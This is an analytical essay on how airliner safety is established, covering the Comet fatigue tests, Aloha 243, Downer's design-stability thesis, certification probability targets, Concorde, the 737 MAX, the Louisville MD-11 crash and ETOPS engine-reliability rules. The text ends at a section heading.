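The Air Registration Board decided that manufacturers should provide at least two airframes of certain new designs, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. According to the FAA, a new British rule in 1956 required the fatigue test to use a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work".

These lessons came too late for the original Comet. The government told Parliament that the Comet I could not return to airline use without extensive and costly changes (Hansard, 1955). A redesigned Comet entered airline service in October 1958, the same month as the Boeing 707, so de Havilland had lost most of its lead. The industry as a whole benefited more, partly because de Havilland openly shared what it had learned.

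The crashes also changed how engineers designed aircraft structures. The Comet was a safe-life design: its makers estimated how long the structure would last without serious cracking and planned to repair or replace parts after that. This works only if the estimate is right. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016), in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*, explain that airliner designers turned to fail-safe design in the late 1950s. A fail-safe structure can lose one part and still carry the load through others, long enough for inspectors to notice the damage. In a cabin, for example, straps across the skin can stop a crack from spreading, but the Comet's basic shell had none.

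Fail-safe design had its own problems. At first the rules did not require full-scale tests. Later they required them for some new designs, but regulators exempted others that resembled types already tested, which they no longer allow. Fail-safe aircraft were also vulnerable to fatigue as they aged, and in 1977 an old Boeing 707 of this kind lost part of its tail to it.

The next approach, damage-tolerant design, assumes that flaws are already present. The US Air Force, which had relied on safe-life predictions, adopted it after an F-111 lost a wing in 1969 because of an undetected flaw in the metal. Engineers work out how fast a crack could grow and how large it could get before the structure failed. Airlines then have to inspect often enough to find the crack before it reaches that size. The method relies less on predicting when the first crack will appear, but engineers still have to know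 how cracks grow.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when about eighteen feet of its cabin roof tore away. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died. The pilots landed the plane with everyone else alive, though 65 people were injured.

The 737's cabin had a fail-safe skin. Straps divided it into panels about ten inches square, so that a crack would turn at a strap and open a small flap, letting the air out gently. The design allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes Boeing's tests. Engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section to imitate debris from a broken engine, and the skin flapped open as intended. They also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, without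 producing any major cracks.

But that fuselage was new, properly glued and kept in a dry building. The Aloha aircraft was nineteen years old and worked in warm, salty air. The glue between its skin panels had partly failed, which put extra stress on the rivets and let in salt water that corroded the metal. Tiny cracks formed at many neighbouring rivet holes and suddenly joined into one that was too long for the straps to stop. As with the Comet, the manufacturer had run many test cycles, but on a fuselage that differed in important ways from the one in service.

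Downer, a sociologist of technology, calls this an "epistemic accident", meaning one that happens because a well-founded engineering belief turns out to be wrong. Downer argues that such accidents are unavoidable, because no test can reproduce every condition of real use and engineers have to judge which conditions to leave out. They are also likely to happen again until someone corrects the belief, as the second Comet crash suggests.

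"Unavoidable" may be too strong for these two cases. Harper knew that an overload could distort the fatigue test, and a test on an unused cabin would probably have exposed the danger. The industry already knew that some early 737s had faults that led to cracking, and US accident investigators criticised Aloha's maintenance. Downer accepts that people can reasonably dispute whether Aloha is a good example, but the broader argument does not depend on it. That argument is that some beliefs about a machine will be wrong in ways that only use reveals, and that there will be more such beliefs about a new kind of machine than about a familiar one. Downer therefore sees airliner manufacturers' caution in changing their designs as an important reason for their good safety record.

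## How airliners are certified: Concorde and the Boeing 737 MAX

Type certification is a regulator's approval of an aircraft or engine design, required before the aircraft may carry passengers. It usually takes at least five years for a new airliner. The manufacturer and the regulator (the FAA in the United States) first agree on which rules apply, normally those in force on the day of the application. If the rules did not anticipate a feature of the design, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer must then show that the design meets each rule, using calculations, ground tests and test flights. For example, the wings must carry one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service, and everyone must be able to leave a full cabin in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked.

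After it approves a design, the FAA can still issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order for airlines to inspect, repair or stop flying a type of aircraft.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Regulators allow each critical system one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They derived this limit from the accident record of the early jet age, when airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, and pilot error, weather and other factors caused the rest. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one accident caused by systems in every ten million hours.

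They then had to divide that allowance among the systems. They assumed that an airliner had about a hundred possible failures that could each destroy it, and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

European guidance describes the figure of a hundred as arbitrary. Walter Tye, who had questioned the Comet tank test, later explained this approach in *Systematic Safety* (1982), which he wrote with E. Lloyd.

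The standard would be too weak today if aircraft only just met it. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the world's commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. If each aircraft had the hundred possible catastrophic failures that regulators assumed, and each occurred at the permitted rate, system failures alone would cause about eight catastrophic accidents a year. In the decade to 2025, there were about three fatal accidents a year from all causes. Airliners must therefore have fewer possible catastrophic failures than regulators assumed, or their systems must be more reliable than the rules require.

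Less serious failures have looser limits. A "hazardous" failure, which could kill a few people or leave the crew barely able to cope, is allowed once in ten million hours. A "major" one, which makes the crew's work significantly harder, is allowed once in 100,000. A manufacturer's judgement of how bad a failure would be can therefore change the required reliability ten-thousandfold.

### How safe airliners are now

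ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, counted four fatal accidents in 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, down from ten fatal accidents in 2024. The rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. The Flight Safety Foundation attributes 260 of the 387 deaths to the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad.

Four accidents are too few to show a trend, and organisations count them differently. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 2025. Its average for 2021 to 2025, one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights (about 0.18 per million), is a better guide to the current risk. ICAO's count covers scheduled flights, so it probably leaves out the UPS cargo aircraft that crashed at Louisville in November 2025, which Boeing lists as a charter flight. Boeing's count omits the Air India crash because investigators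 had not settled how to classify it when Boeing published its figures.

The long decline in fatal accidents appears in every set of figures. By Boeing's count, the fatal accident rate fell by 60% between the decade ending in 2015 and the one ending in 2025. Only 31 of the 645 fatal jet accidents since 1959 happened in the later decade. For every million departures, the oldest jets, including the Comet and the Boeing 707, had about three fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft.

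### Downer's puzzle

In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) asks how regulators could have predicted such reliability before the aircraft had flown. Officially, they combine tests with calculation. If two independent parts each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. Engineers can therefore test each part to the lower standard and multiply the two probabilities.

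The multiplication works only if the failures are independent, and often they are not. Birds fly in flocks, so a flight that loses one engine to them is more likely than usual to lose the other. An engine can also explode and damage its neighbour. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent parts.

The tests involve judgement too. When engineers fire birds into an engine, they use freshly killed ones because thawed birds have lost moisture, and they still argue about which species to use, how many and how fast. Such uncertainties hardly matter for a machine that may fail once in a thousand hours, but a single wrong assumption in the calculation could ruin a claim about a billion hours. Thousands of near-identical airliners have now flown long enough to check such claims, and Downer finds that modern types, except Concorde, have been about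 as reliable as the regulators said. This is hard to explain, because the uncertainties in the tests suggest that nobody should be able to predict such reliability or even design an airliner that achieves it.

Downer answers that regulators do not really rely on the tests and calculations. In practice, they look at how earlier aircraft have performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and assume the new design will be about as reliable as the old ones. An insurer estimates a new customer's risk in much the same way.

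Three things make this possible. The first is service experience, the record of how aircraft have behaved in real use, which reveals rare faults that no test would have included. The second is that the industry learns from those faults. It sometimes searches the ocean floor for years to find the cause of one crash, and Boeing collects the lessons in a volume that its designers consult when planning a new airliner. The third is what Downer calls design stability. Manufacturers change their designs very little, so the record of earlier models still predicts how a new one will behave.

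The three depend on one another. Many of the lessons are as specific as those from the Aloha accident, so a manufacturer that adopted a different structure would lose the benefit of them. Manufacturers therefore put off attractive innovations, often until air forces have used them for decades. Predicting reliability is easier than achieving it, because a regulator needs only a similar earlier design and good data on its failures, even if nobody has made the design more reliable.

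Downer concludes that aviation has learned how to make one kind of aircraft reliable, rather than how to make complex machines reliable in general. Anyone with a fundamentally different design would have to start almost from the beginning. Downer doubts official predictions about nuclear reactors for the same reason, since reactors are few and varied.

Downer's account probably understates what formal testing contributes. Many of the required tests were added because of crashes. After the Comet crashes, for example, the rules began to require a fatigue test on an unused cabin. But Downer's main claim can be checked, because it implies that airliners with unusual designs should be less safe than regulators expected.

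### Concorde

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together, departed from established airliner design more than any other Western jet. It cruised at 1,354 mph, over twice the speed of other airliners. That speed required a triangular wing, which forced the aircraft to land at a steep nose-up angle. It therefore needed unusual landing gear and a nose that tilted down so that the pilots could see the runway. It also needed heat-resistant alloys because air friction heated its skin. Only 14 Concordes entered service.

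Concorde's 24 years without a fatal accident were weak evidence of safety because it made so few flights, though people often called it one of the safest airliners in the world. By the rule of three, some 50,000 flights without a fatal crash are compatible with a rate as high as 60 fatal crashes per million flights, hundreds of times the current airline rate.

On 25 July 2000, a Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of metal that had fallen from another airliner. A tyre burst, and a large piece of it struck the underside of the wing. Fuel poured out of a ruptured tank and caught fire. The aircraft crashed into a hotel, and 113 people died, four of them on the ground.

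Downer puts Concorde's total at about 50,000 flights, with one fatal crash, which is a rate of 20 per million. Downer also says that Boeing 737s made about 232 million flights over the same period, which looks far too high. Boeing's crash counts and rates imply that the first two generations of 737 have ever made only about 136 million departures, and the third generation, which entered service in the late 1990s, could not have added almost 100 million by 2003. Downer's point still holds, because the 737 had made well over a thousand times as many flights as Concorde.

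Those first two generations of 737 had 72 fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft, or about 0.53 per million departures. Concorde's rate was nearly forty times as high, but it is based on one crash in 50,000 flights, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 110 per million. An aircraft as safe as those 737s would have had roughly a 1 in 40 chance of crashing at least once in that many flights. Concorde was probably less safe than they were, but nobody can say by how much. The oldest jets are a fairer comparison for a design from the 1960s. At their rate, the chance of at least one crash would have been about 1 in 7, so it is unclear whether Concorde was less safe than they were.

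Concorde's smaller failures are better evidence. French investigators found 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres, and in six of them debris had punctured a fuel tank. The tyre problem came partly from the aircraft's unusual design. Its wing produced little lift at low speed, so it took off very fast and on heavily loaded wheels. This supports Downer's argument, but the earlier cases also show that even a small fleet can provide useful warnings. After an incident at Washington in 1979, the manufacturers and airlines improved the wheels, tyres and inspections, but they did not line the fuel tanks with Kevlar until after the Paris crash.

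Downer thinks regulators should have refused to certify Concorde because its design was too unfamiliar, and that they probably would have refused without the political investment in it. The Soviet equivalent, the Tupolev Tu-144, made only 55 passenger flights. It crashed twice, but neither crash was on a passenger flight.

### Innovations that did reach airliners

Airliners have changed a good deal, which is a difficulty for Downer. Two of the largest changes were fly-by-wire controls, in which computers and electrical signals connect the pilot to the control surfaces, and composites, materials such as carbon fibre set in plastic. Downer argues that neither was really untried, because military aircraft had used both for decades. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi disputed this in a 2016 study of the Boeing 787, which has a composite fuselage and wings. They found that many aviation engineers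 saw the move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer acknowledges this finding in a footnote, but replies that it only shows how conservative the industry's idea of innovation is.

This reply understates the change. Earlier airliners had composite tails and smaller parts, but building a whole pressurised fuselage from composites required new factories, new inspection methods and new ways of showing that damage would not spread. If "stable design" covers a change that large, it is hard to see what the term would exclude.

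Accident rates also give Downer's critics some support. The Airbus A320, which introduced digital fly-by-wire to airliners in 1988, and its close relatives have had about 0.07 fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft per million departures. The rate for the third-generation 737, a much more conservative design of the 1990s, is 0.08. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents*, a statistics website, attributes the falling accident rate to new technology in each generation of aircraft and to incremental improvements. Airbus has an interest in this explanation because it sells new aircraft, and newer aircraft also tend to fly for richer airlines. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that any large change from the old design makes an airliner less safe.

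The A320 did go through a period of learning, with three fatal crashes in its first four years. In the third, near Strasbourg in 1992, investigators suspected that the crew had meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. The display showed the angle as "3.3" and the rate as "33". Crews could not have made this mistake in an old mechanical cockpit. Airbus changed the display after the crash.

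The 787's worst early problem came from its new lithium-ion batteries, not its composites. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013 batteries failed on two aircraft within nine days. The whole fleet had then flown fewer than 100,000 hours, so the observed rate was at least 200 times the estimate. The FAA grounded the type for three months, and Boeing put the batteries in steel boxes that vented any smoke overboard.

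Design stability therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and to apply to parts more than to whole aircraft. A new airliner can inherit most of its reliability from older ones and still contain a few parts for which the old record is no evidence. A calculated probability of one in ten million deserves the most suspicion when it concerns those parts. It is difficult to get people to examine them closely, especially when the manufacturer has reasons to describe the aircraft as nearly unchanged.

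### The 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a new version of the A320 with more economical engines. Instead of designing a new aircraft, it decided to put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The new engines were too big to hang in the old position, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. When the aircraft flew with its nose unusually high, the engine housings produced extra lift that tended to push the nose higher still. The control column then felt too light to meet the certification rules.

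Boeing dealt with this by adding a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When its inputs indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS swivelled the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the original design, it would act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and only if two kinds of measurement agreed: the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the acceleration. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition and let the software move the tail about four times as far.

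The new version could therefore act on a reading from a single sensor, because the aircraft had two small vanes on the sides of the nose but the software used only one at a time. If that vane wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, wait five seconds after the pilot corrected it, and push again. Boeing had used a safer version of MCAS on a military tanker. That version compared two sensors, and a pilot could override it by pulling back on the column.

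Boeing allowed this arrangement because it classed a false activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, not a catastrophic one, and a single sensor was reliable enough for that class. It based this on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem as a runaway tail motor, which was familiar to them, and start to correct it within about three seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other effects of a faulty vane, including a loudly shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. In one test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the outcome catastrophic.

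On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A recently fitted vane had been reading about 21 degrees too high. The same fault had occurred on that aircraft the day before. That crew landed safely after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested switching off the tail motor, but their report did not make the danger clear, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar false activation, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total deaths to 346. These three flights are the only ones known to have had this failure in service.

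### How the function got past the gate

The FAA certified the MAX as a variant of the existing 737. Under this procedure, the newest rules apply mainly to the parts that have changed, so the MAX did not need the modern system for displaying and ranking warnings that a new design would have required. The procedure avoids the waste of examining a proven wing again, and manufacturers would make fewer improvements if each one were as expensive to certify as a new design. But the procedure also gives manufacturers an incentive to treat changes as small.

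Pilot training increased that incentive. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to fly the MAX without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of a million dollars per aircraft if its pilots needed it. Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and most pilots first heard of it after the Lion Air crash.

Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. Congress lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' staff, who act on the agency's behalf but are paid by the manufacturer. The FAA has done this for decades, partly because it cannot hire enough specialists and partly because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. By late 2016 it had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. The agency kept the power to refuse the design, but an international panel of regulators later found that it had not properly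 understood MCAS, because Boeing had not clearly explained how the function had changed.

In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes the 737 MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings rather than to the unavoidable gaps in knowledge behind some older accidents. That seems right, because engineers had known for decades not to let one faulty sensor endanger an aircraft. Downer also points out that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications, but can never perfectly define the difference.

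### The estimate of fifteen crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to deal with a runaway horizontal stabilizer on the tail, but did not mention MCAS by name. In December 2018 the agency's analysts estimated that if Boeing did not fix the software, a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 fatal crashes over its life.

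That was far outside the certification standard. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 40 years, the fleet would fly about 580 million hours. Over that time, a failure at the permitted rate of one per billion flight hours would cause about 0.6 crashes. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying because it judged that the directive would reduce the danger enough for the months Boeing needed to change the software.

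The estimate was also much too optimistic. Fifteen crashes in a fleet of that size would be about one per 13,000 aircraft-years, but by March 2019 the MAX had crashed twice in fewer than 400. The analysts had again assumed that nearly all crews would respond correctly, although the crash they were analysing was evidence against this. As with the Comet in 1954, officials kept an aircraft in service after one crash because of a belief that the crash had given them reason to doubt.

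Other regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did. China acted the day after the second crash, and the European Union a day later. The FAA said on 12 March that it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage that linked the two crashes.

The grounding lasted twenty months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared both vanes and switched off if they disagreed. The new version acted only once each time the nose rose too high, and it never overpowered a pilot pulling on the column. The FAA also required simulator training.

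These changes appear to have worked, but the MAX has not yet flown enough to show that it is as safe as its predecessor. Boeing's figures put the rate of fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft at 0.87 per million departures for the first generation of 737, 0.27 for the second, 0.08 for the third and 0.27 for the MAX. The decline over the first three generations is a good example of iterative refinement, though better training and air traffic control also helped. The MAX's two crashes at that rate imply about 7.4 million departures by the end of 2025, nearly 7 million of them after the grounding and without another such crash. By the rule of three, this only rules out a rate above about 0.43 per million, roughly five times that of the third generation.

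### The reforms and their limits

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command, and about significant changes to it. The FAA must individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. It may not delegate decisions about new and critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns.

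A separate FAA rule on system safety took effect in September 2024. For new designs, it explicitly forbids any single failure from having a catastrophic result, however unlikely. It also limits faults that can stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous. European rules had already banned catastrophic single failures, and an advisory group had recommended similar American rules in 2002, long before the MAX.

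The ban would not have stopped the original MCAS, because Boeing had not classified a false activation as catastrophic. The 2020 law's provision on pilots' responses is probably more important, because it addresses the assumption that led Boeing to misclassify the failure.

The next serious failure began in the factory, which neither reform had targeted. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an exit that the airline did not need. The seats beside it happened to be empty, and nobody died.

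Boeing workers had opened the plug at the factory so that others could repair rivets, then closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place. They made no record of the work, so nobody knew to inspect it. The aircraft flew for about ten weeks before the panel came off. The NTSB concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA for ineffective inspections, since the agency had known of repeated problems with Boeing's records of removed parts.

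Downer, writing soon after the accident, found it more worrying than an obscure technical failure, because fitting bolts is among the easiest parts of building a reliable aircraft. A company that gets this wrong may also have stopped making the expensive, hard-to-justify choices that design stability depends on. That inference goes well beyond what one set of missing bolts can show, and Downer partly concedes this by warning against drawing large conclusions from small samples, but the MAX crashes make it more plausible.

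The FAA grounded aircraft with the same plug until airlines had inspected them. It also limited Boeing to building 38 MAXs a month, and raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025, after reviewing the factory. This gate on the rate of production, which the agency had seldom used before, let it put pressure on Boeing without grounding aircraft that had passed inspection.

The small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10 were still waiting for certification in January 2026. Boeing then expected approval later that year and first deliveries in 2027. The 2020 law required a modern warning system on any airliner certified after December 2022, but Congress exempted these two versions on the grounds that one cockpit layout for all MAXs would be safer for pilots. In return, it required Boeing to add further protection against faulty vanes to every MAX.

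A fault in the engine's anti-icing system caused more delay. If pilots leave the system on for more than about five minutes in dry air, it can overheat the engine's inlet, and parts might break off and hit the aircraft. Boeing asked the FAA to certify the MAX 7 before a permanent fix was ready, but withdrew the request a few weeks after the door-plug accident. MAXs already in service have the same fault but kept flying, with pilots instructed to switch the system off in time. Regulators commonly treat a fault more strictly in an aircraft waiting for approval than in one that airlines already depend on.

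### Louisville: ten warnings

The crash at Louisville on 4 November 2025 tests whether the industry still learns from small failures, because the aircraft had been in service for decades. As the UPS cargo plane, a McDonnell Douglas MD-11, lifted off, its left engine and the pylon holding it tore away from the wing. The plane rose no more than about 30 feet and crashed into an industrial area. The crash killed 15 people, the three crew members and 12 people on the ground, according to *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* (Homendy, 2026).

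The rear of the pylon hung from the wing by two metal lugs side by side, with a steel bearing inside them. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, fatigue cracks started all the way round a groove on the inside of the bearing's outer ring and grew until the ring split in two. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that the broken ring changed how the load fell on the lugs, and that both lugs then cracked and gave way when the strain was greatest.

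Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas in 1997, knew that the ring could break. It thought this was not dangerous because its analysis suggested that cracks in the lugs would hardly grow, and that if one lug failed the other would hold. But the two lugs shared a bearing, so one broken ring could damage both. Such common-cause failures make it unreliable to multiply the probabilities of individual failures.

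The NTSB found ten earlier failures of these bearings. The first report reached Boeing in 2002 and described a broken ring and a bent lug. In September 2007 mechanics found a broken ring and a cracked lug on another aircraft, which had made only 6,058 flights. Boeing's safety board reviewed that case and told the FAA it was not a safety issue. Melanie Violette, an FAA adviser, testified that the agency did not learn of the cracked lug through the review process, and that the decision might have been very different if it had.

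Boeing responded to the failures by designing a new bearing without the groove, and in 2008 it recommended the new bearing to airlines. But it did so in a service letter, a format for routine information, and did not mention the cracked lug. In a second letter in 2011, Boeing told airlines that a broken bearing would not endanger a flight, and it still allowed them to fit the old type. UPS read both letters and decided it did not need to do anything more.

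The warnings were also split between Boeing and the FAA. Operators reported seven of the ten failures to Boeing and four to the FAA. They reported only two to both and one to neither. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the first case, and its officials could not explain why the company had treated only some of the failures as possible safety issues.

In 2014 Boeing asked to postpone the first detailed inspection of the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260, and the FAA agreed. The Associated Press article *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (Funk, 2026) notes that the aircraft had made 21,043 flights when it crashed, so the original schedule would have required the inspection by then. Even the original limit was too high, though. AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976* lists five failures before 2010, all between 6,058 and 13,650 flights.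 Boeing had based the new limit on a calculation of how long the metal would last, even though parts of the joint had already failed much sooner in service.

These reports are easier to pick out now than they were at the time. Under its agreement with the FAA on aircraft in service, Boeing sends the agency about 4,000 reports a year. About half describe possible safety issues, and only 50 to 100 lead to airworthiness directives. Even so, the reports of damaged lugs should have stood out, because Boeing's whole case for safety depended on the lugs staying sound.

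Four days after the crash, the FAA (2025) issued an emergency order grounding all MD-11s until their operators had inspected them. UPS found broken rings on three of its remaining 26 aircraft and retired all 26. In May 2026 the FAA let the MD-11 return to service on the condition that operators replace the bearings every 4,000 flights, and FedEx resumed flights. By July 2026 the NTSB had not published its final report, but officials from Boeing and the FAA had acknowledged at its hearing that they had misunderstood the risk.

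## Twin-engine flights over oceans: permission that grows with the record

An airliner with two engines can fly on one, but it then has to reach an airport before the other fails. For this reason, American rules long kept such aircraft near airports. Since 1977 the FAA has let them fly farther away in steps, and the later steps depend on how reliably the engines have run. This is an unusually exact form of staged permission. The permission relies on one engine to back up the other, much as Boeing relied on one pylon lug to back up the other on the aircraft that crashed at Louisville.

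### The 60-minute rule

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), a guide for airlines, traces the restriction to 1936, when an airline flying an aircraft with two piston engines had to show that its route had usable airfields at least every 100 miles. In 1953 regulators required airliners with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes' flight of an adequate airport, calculated with one engine stopped and no wind. They exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964.

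The FAA could grant exceptions, and in 1977 it allowed flights up to 75 minutes from an airport in the Caribbean. Jet engines were becoming more reliable, and airlines wanted to fly twin-engine aircraft directly between the United States and Europe. In June 1985 the FAA set out how airlines could get permission for 120 minutes, and in 1988 it raised the maximum to 180. These flights became known as ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes. From 2000, airlines could fly up to 207 minutes from an airport in the North Pacific when nearer airports were unavailable. The FAA (2007) then turned its guidance into binding rules and allowed longer diversions, with no fixed limit in some parts of the world.

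### What the manufacturer and the airline must show

ETOPS needs two approvals, one for the combination of aircraft and engine and one for the airline. The terms for the aircraft are in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to its design rules. The combination must normally have accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours in service around the world. The FAA then looks at how often crews have had to shut down an engine in flight, averaged over the past 12 months. The limits are:

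- 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport
- 0.02 for flights up to 180 minutes
- 0.01 for anything longer

The manufacturer must also find the cause of each shutdown and each loss of thrust control, and show that it has an effective fix. It does not need a fix if it cannot determine the cause, if no fix is technically feasible, or if the fleet's shutdown rate is 0.02 or lower (0.01 for flights beyond 180 minutes). An aircraft with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can get approval for 120 minutes only with a list of fixes that should lower the rate to 0.02.

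Boeing and the engine maker General Electric had asked for some exceptions, because even very reliable engines occasionally fail for reasons nobody can find. The FAA agreed, but it would not let manufacturers stop fixing faults once they predicted the rate would just meet the limit. It had learned from earlier approvals that unforeseen problems could push the rate up again.

An airline needs 12 months of experience with the same aircraft and engine before it can fly 120-minute routes. It needs another 12 months on those routes before it can fly 180-minute ones. The FAA can shorten these periods if the airline has equivalent experience.

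Monitoring continues after approval. If the shutdown rate of the world fleet rises above the limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can order changes or withdraw the approval. It does not withdraw an airline's approval for a high rate alone, because chance has a large effect in small fleets. If an airline has ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day, one shutdown in a year gives it a rate of 0.014. An airline with a hundred such aircraft could have seven shutdowns and stay below 0.01. The FAA therefore looks for a shared cause, and can shorten the permitted diversion or revoke the approval if the airline's procedures are at fault.

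This gate works well partly because it is based on single-engine shutdowns, which are common enough to measure and normally end with the aircraft landing safely on the other engine. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, 250,000 engine-hours would include about five shutdowns. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.006 to 0.047, which is a good reason to keep counting after approval. Double failures are far too rare to measure this way, so regulators have to calculate their probability from the rate of single failures.

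### The chance of losing both engines

Suppose an aircraft whose engines just meet the 0.02 limit flies for eight hours, always three hours from the nearest airport. Each engine has a 0.00002 chance of shutting down in any given hour.

Chance that one of the two engines shuts down during the flight: 2 × 8 × 0.00002 = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100

Chance that the other shuts down during the three-hour diversion: 3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000

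Chance of both: 0.00032 × 0.00006 = 0.0000000192, or about 1 in 52 million flights

That is about 2.4 double failures per billion flight hours, somewhat more than the one per billion that regulators allow for a catastrophic failure of a critical system. But the example is pessimistic, because real flights spend only part of their time so far from an airport. Even at this rate, a thousand such flights a day would produce one double failure about every 140 years.

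The calculation also shows why more reliable engines can justify longer diversions. The risk is proportional to the length of the diversion and to the square of the shutdown rate. Extending the diversion from one hour to three therefore triples the risk, but halving the shutdown rate cuts it to a quarter.

### Why the multiplication can fail

The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently. But a single problem can make both fail (a common-cause failure), because they burn fuel from the same aircraft, fly through the same air and are often serviced by the same mechanics.

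Fuel problems have cut power to both engines on several flights. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel because ground staff had loaded too little, and the pilots glided it to a disused airfield. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost its fuel through a leak over the Atlantic, and its crew glided it to the Azores. In January 2008 ice in the fuel system of a British Airways Boeing 777 restricted the flow to both engines as it approached Heathrow. The plane landed short of the runway, but nobody died. Both engines kept running at low thrust, so neither would have counted as a shutdown under the FAA's definition.

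Extra engines give little protection against such causes. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over Indonesia and lost all four engines. The crew restarted them in time to land at Jakarta.

Mechanics can also make the same mistake on each engine. The FAA recorded ten cases between 1982 and its 2007 rule in which maintenance errors caused more than one engine to fail.

If even a small proportion of shutdowns have a cause that also stops the other engine, the chance of losing both can be much higher than the calculation for independent failures gives. Suppose the proportion is one in a thousand. The chance of losing both engines in the example above is then at least 0.00032 × 0.001, or about 1 in 3 million flights, roughly seventeen times the figure for independent failures. Shared causes become the larger danger once they account for more than about one shutdown in 17,000.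 A fleet could record hundreds of shutdowns before having one with a shared cause.

An average shutdown rate can also hide a group of bad engines. General Electric warned in its comments on the 2007 rule that unreliable parts from other suppliers might affect only some aircraft. It had a commercial interest, since it sells parts too, but the statistical point is sound. If a tenth of aircraft had two engines with a shutdown rate of 0.11 and the rest had engines with a rate of 0.01, the average would still be 0.02, but independent double failures would be more than three times as common as that average implies. The FAA declined to add special rules, saying that all approved parts must meet the same standards.

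The FAA's rules address several causes that could make both engines fail. Airlines should avoid scheduling the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit. If they cannot, they need procedures to stop a mechanic from making the same mistake on both, and must check the work. New twin-engine designs must warn the crew of low fuel while there is still enough to reach an airport.

Once independent engine failures are rare enough, other emergencies matter more. The FAA put the rate of cargo fires at about one per ten million flight hours, about forty times the rate of double engine failure in the example. A four-engine aircraft can also have a cargo fire, or lose cabin pressure and have to descend to 10,000 feet, where it burns more fuel. Boeing studied a four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour route with normal fuel reserves and found that if it lost pressure between about 7 and 12½ hours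 into the flight, it could not reach its destination or return to its starting point. In 2007 the FAA therefore extended many of the ETOPS requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines flying more than 180 minutes from an airport.

It also decided that a shutdown rate of 0.01 was low enough for all diversions longer than 180 minutes. The aircraft's other systems, such as its supply of fire suppressant, would then limit the length of the diversion. European regulators preferred a rate that fell from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for a ten-hour one. Both approaches were based on the likelihood of independent failures.

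### Approval before any service

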